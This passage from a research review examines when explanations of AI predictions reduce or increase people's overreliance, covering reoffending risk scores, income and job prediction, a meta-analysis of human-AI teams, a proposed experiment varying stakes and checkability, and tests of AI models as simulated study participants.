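An explanation can still show whether an error in a defendant's record determined his risk label, as a counterfactual might have done for Loomis. It can also expose bad reasoning, as in Fok and Weld's example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They argue that exposing bad reasoning rarely improves decisions, because the AI may be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. In the second case, a person who rejects the advice makes a mistake. With defendants, the AI is often wrong for a plausible reason, since several prior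 offences are a credible reason to expect another from someone who never reoffends.

### Intuition and expectations

People who cannot verify an answer have to rely on what they already believe. Chen and colleagues studied this in 2023 by asking 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Everyone decided 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's prediction, which was wrong on six. Half of the predictions came with a LIME explanation, and the rest came with the two most similar people in the training data and the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

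Participants overrode the AI based on their intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI's limitations. One ignored a prediction that contradicted what they knew about truck drivers' pay. Another, who knew little about an occupation and saw nothing unbelievable in the explanation, felt more comfortable relying on the AI. A third saw the prediction "professor" beside highlighted medical words, a possible warning of an error, but decided that the person could be a medical professor and accepted the prediction.

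LIME did not improve on people's unaided decisions, and it increased overreliance. Similar examples reduced overreliance and led to complementary performance. Copying the true answers of the similar people would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions, so participants could not have achieved complementary performance that way. The examples seem to have helped partly by showing when the AI had been wrong about someone similar.

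That is evidence about the AI's reliability, not proof of the answer, so it counts against the strictest version of Fok and Weld's argument. The evidence is modest, though, because most participants had a graduate degree and experience with machine learning, and because Wang and Yin found that showing similar examples did worse than showing feature contributions.

An explanation can also fail when people have everything they need to check it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. The researchers wrote the scores presented as AI advice, making three accurate and three 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills.

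When the score was too low, the bars in the chart were also too low. One chart showed an applicant's final grade strongly lowering the score, although the CV listed an above-average grade. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such contradictions to help people notice that the score was wrong.

People found the wrong scores more surprising than the accurate ones. Their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 26.9 points on average, and from the accurate scores by 14.7. But the charts did not make the wrong scores any more surprising, and people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = .003). With accurate scores, the charts made no detectable difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the system better.

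The finding about wrong scores came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers based the "true" scores on the judgement of six graduate students. Still, it suggests that a checkable answer helps only if a person makes the comparison, and a neat chart may make that seem unnecessary.

### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

Tasks also differ in how well people do without help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations.

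People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which of them was better:

- When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.66).
- When the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54, 95% interval −0.71 to −0.37).

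One experiment in the analysis, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, shows this with the same screen design, participant pool and AI accuracy across tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Adding a person helped with the photographs and hurt with the hotel reviews, though neither task put anyone's freedom or money at risk. Predicting reoffending resembles the hotel reviews in that the AI was more accurate than unaided people, at 69.2% against 63.7% in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment. If people do worse than the AI with defendants and better with photographs, the cause may be their ability rather than the stakes.

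Explanations made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, and neither did confidence scores or the type of participant. Some kinds of explanation may still help, because the analysis pooled all kinds and harm from one could cancel out a benefit from another. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on features of the experiment, but they had too few studies to test this.

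The room for improvement differs too. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate a limit on what an explanation could add:

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

R(X) is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information X about each case, and R(∅) is the best average result without looking at the case. As with the fraud scores, an explanation adds no new facts about the case, so a person can gain only by making better use of the information already there.

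In Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task, half of the defendants reoffended, so R(∅) is 50%. If we use the AI's accuracy of 69.2% as R(X), the largest possible gain over guessing is about 19 percentage points. Unaided people already gained nearly 14, so an explanation could add only 5 to 6 more. With the handwritten digits, guessing is right about 10% of the time and the classifier about 99%. People can read most digits unaided, but on the hard ones an explanation could raise accuracy far more than it could for defendants.

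Guo and colleagues also compared explanations for a simulated decision about whether to biopsy a patient. Examples of similar patients, including counterfactual ones, contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP explanations did, but every explanation contained much less than the patient's own data. This calculation shows how much an ideal reader could learn from each explanation alone, not what doctors would do with it.

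### Outcomes, features and displays

Overreliance means something different when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. The best forecast for each one is "will not reoffend". A judge who accepts it every time is right in 70 cases and, by the usual definition, overrelies on the AI in the other 30, although nobody could have told which defendants would reoffend. Some recorded outcomes are also wrong because offences go undetected.

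Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by what people could expect when they decided, not by how the case turned out. A careful person can often see that a digit is wrongly labelled, but often can't tell at the time that a prediction about a defendant will prove wrong. Equal rates of overreliance on digits and defendants would therefore not mean that people had been equally careless.

The features also differ. Few people would object on principle to a classifier that uses the pixels in the top left corner of an image, but Dodge and colleagues found that many object to a risk score that uses race. A judge might reject an accurate forecast for this reason, and an experiment would count the decision as underreliance. People would also object if a shop used race to decide who got a small discount, so the objection does not require high stakes. Researchers could therefore vary the features and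 the stakes separately.

An explanation can provoke such an objection only if it names the feature. A bar labelled "age" names it, but a bright patch on an X-ray does not. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the related point that radiologists need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, rather than which pixels mattered.

Where an explanation appears may matter too. In the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, LIME coloured words in each biography. One participant complained that the colours made them "think less", and another scanned the pink and blue words instead of reading more of the text. Explanations that showed similar examples made it easier to consider the case first. A heatmap is also laid over the evidence, while a bar chart usually sits beside a defendant's record. The study did not include images,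 so it is only a guess that heatmaps distract people in the same way.

### An experiment that could isolate stakes

Researchers could separate the effect of stakes from these other differences by varying stakes and checkability independently. Some participants would read handwritten digits, which they can check by looking, while others would use old records to forecast reoffending, which they cannot check. Within each task, researchers would tell half the participants that each wrong answer takes a dollar from a donation to a children's hospital, and tell the rest that their answers have no consequences. Everyone would earn the same pay. Reducing a donation does much less harm than wrongful imprisonment, but the harm is real, and the experiment would not endanger any defendant.

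Half of the people in each of these four groups would also see an explanation. The researchers could then estimate

Y = a + b₁E + b₂S + b₃V + b₄ES + b₅EV + b₆SV + b₇ESV

Y is a person's rate of overreliance. E is whether the person sees an explanation, S is whether the stakes are high, and V is whether people can verify the answer, each coded as +½ for yes and −½ for no. b₄ is how much higher stakes change the effect of the explanation, and b₅ is how much being able to verify the answer changes it. b₄ should be large if stakes explain the contrast between images and defendants, and b₅ should be large if Fok and Weld are right.

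If a second task is added and the groups are equal in size, b₄ and b₅ each have the same standard error as the interaction in an experiment on stakes alone, so about 500 people would still be enough to detect a change of half a standard deviation in either. b₇ measures whether stakes matter more when people cannot check the answer. Its standard error is twice as large, so detecting a change of the same size would take about 2,000 people.

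In both tasks, the AI would also need to make the same number of errors and outperform unaided people by about the same margin. The explanation should appear in the same place and format, perhaps as a short list of reasons beside the case. The tasks would still differ, since a digit has no age or race, so the comparison between them would be less well controlled than the comparison between stakes. Johnson found that people given wrong advice made more errors when the stakes were higher, but the experiment included no explanations, so the result cannot be used to predict b₄.

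### AI models as participants

Researchers might save money by testing explanations on AI models first. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five earlier user studies for 14 AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, to see whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. The studies included Chen and colleagues' think-aloud experiment and Warren and colleagues' experiment on the drink-driving limit.

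Spearman's ρ measured agreement between rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average over all models and studies was 0.65. On Chen and colleagues' income task, people did best with similar examples, next best without AI and worst with LIME. All 14 models correlated positively with this ranking, with an average ρ of 0.67.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only three conditions to rank. Three of the six possible orders correlate positively with the human order, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would have a positive correlation half the time. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. On the biography task, the models did so well without advice that explanations could improve their results only slightly, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results.

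They also explain when a model's ranking can be trusted. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average results with two explanations, and εᵢ and εⱼ the model's errors in predicting those averages. The model is certain to put the two in the right order if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

If a model overestimates people's accuracy by 10 points with both explanations, the errors cancel out when the two are compared. If it overestimates by 10 points with one and 2 points with the other, it may reverse a true difference smaller than 8 points. Many of the differences between explanations in the reoffending and fraud experiments were smaller than that.

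The crossed experiment would be even harder for AI models to replace, because it depends on the size of the differences between conditions, not only on how the conditions rank. Suppose an explanation reduces people's overreliance by 20 points at low stakes and by 5 at high stakes. A model that predicted a reduction of 10 points at both levels would rank the conditions correctly at each level but miss the effect of stakes. Kenny and colleagues did not vary the stakes, and they expect AI models to complement tests with people, not replace them. A model could still help researchers test the instructions before they recruit anyone, for example by showing whether it treats a counterfactual as a fact about the defendant, as the eight judges did.
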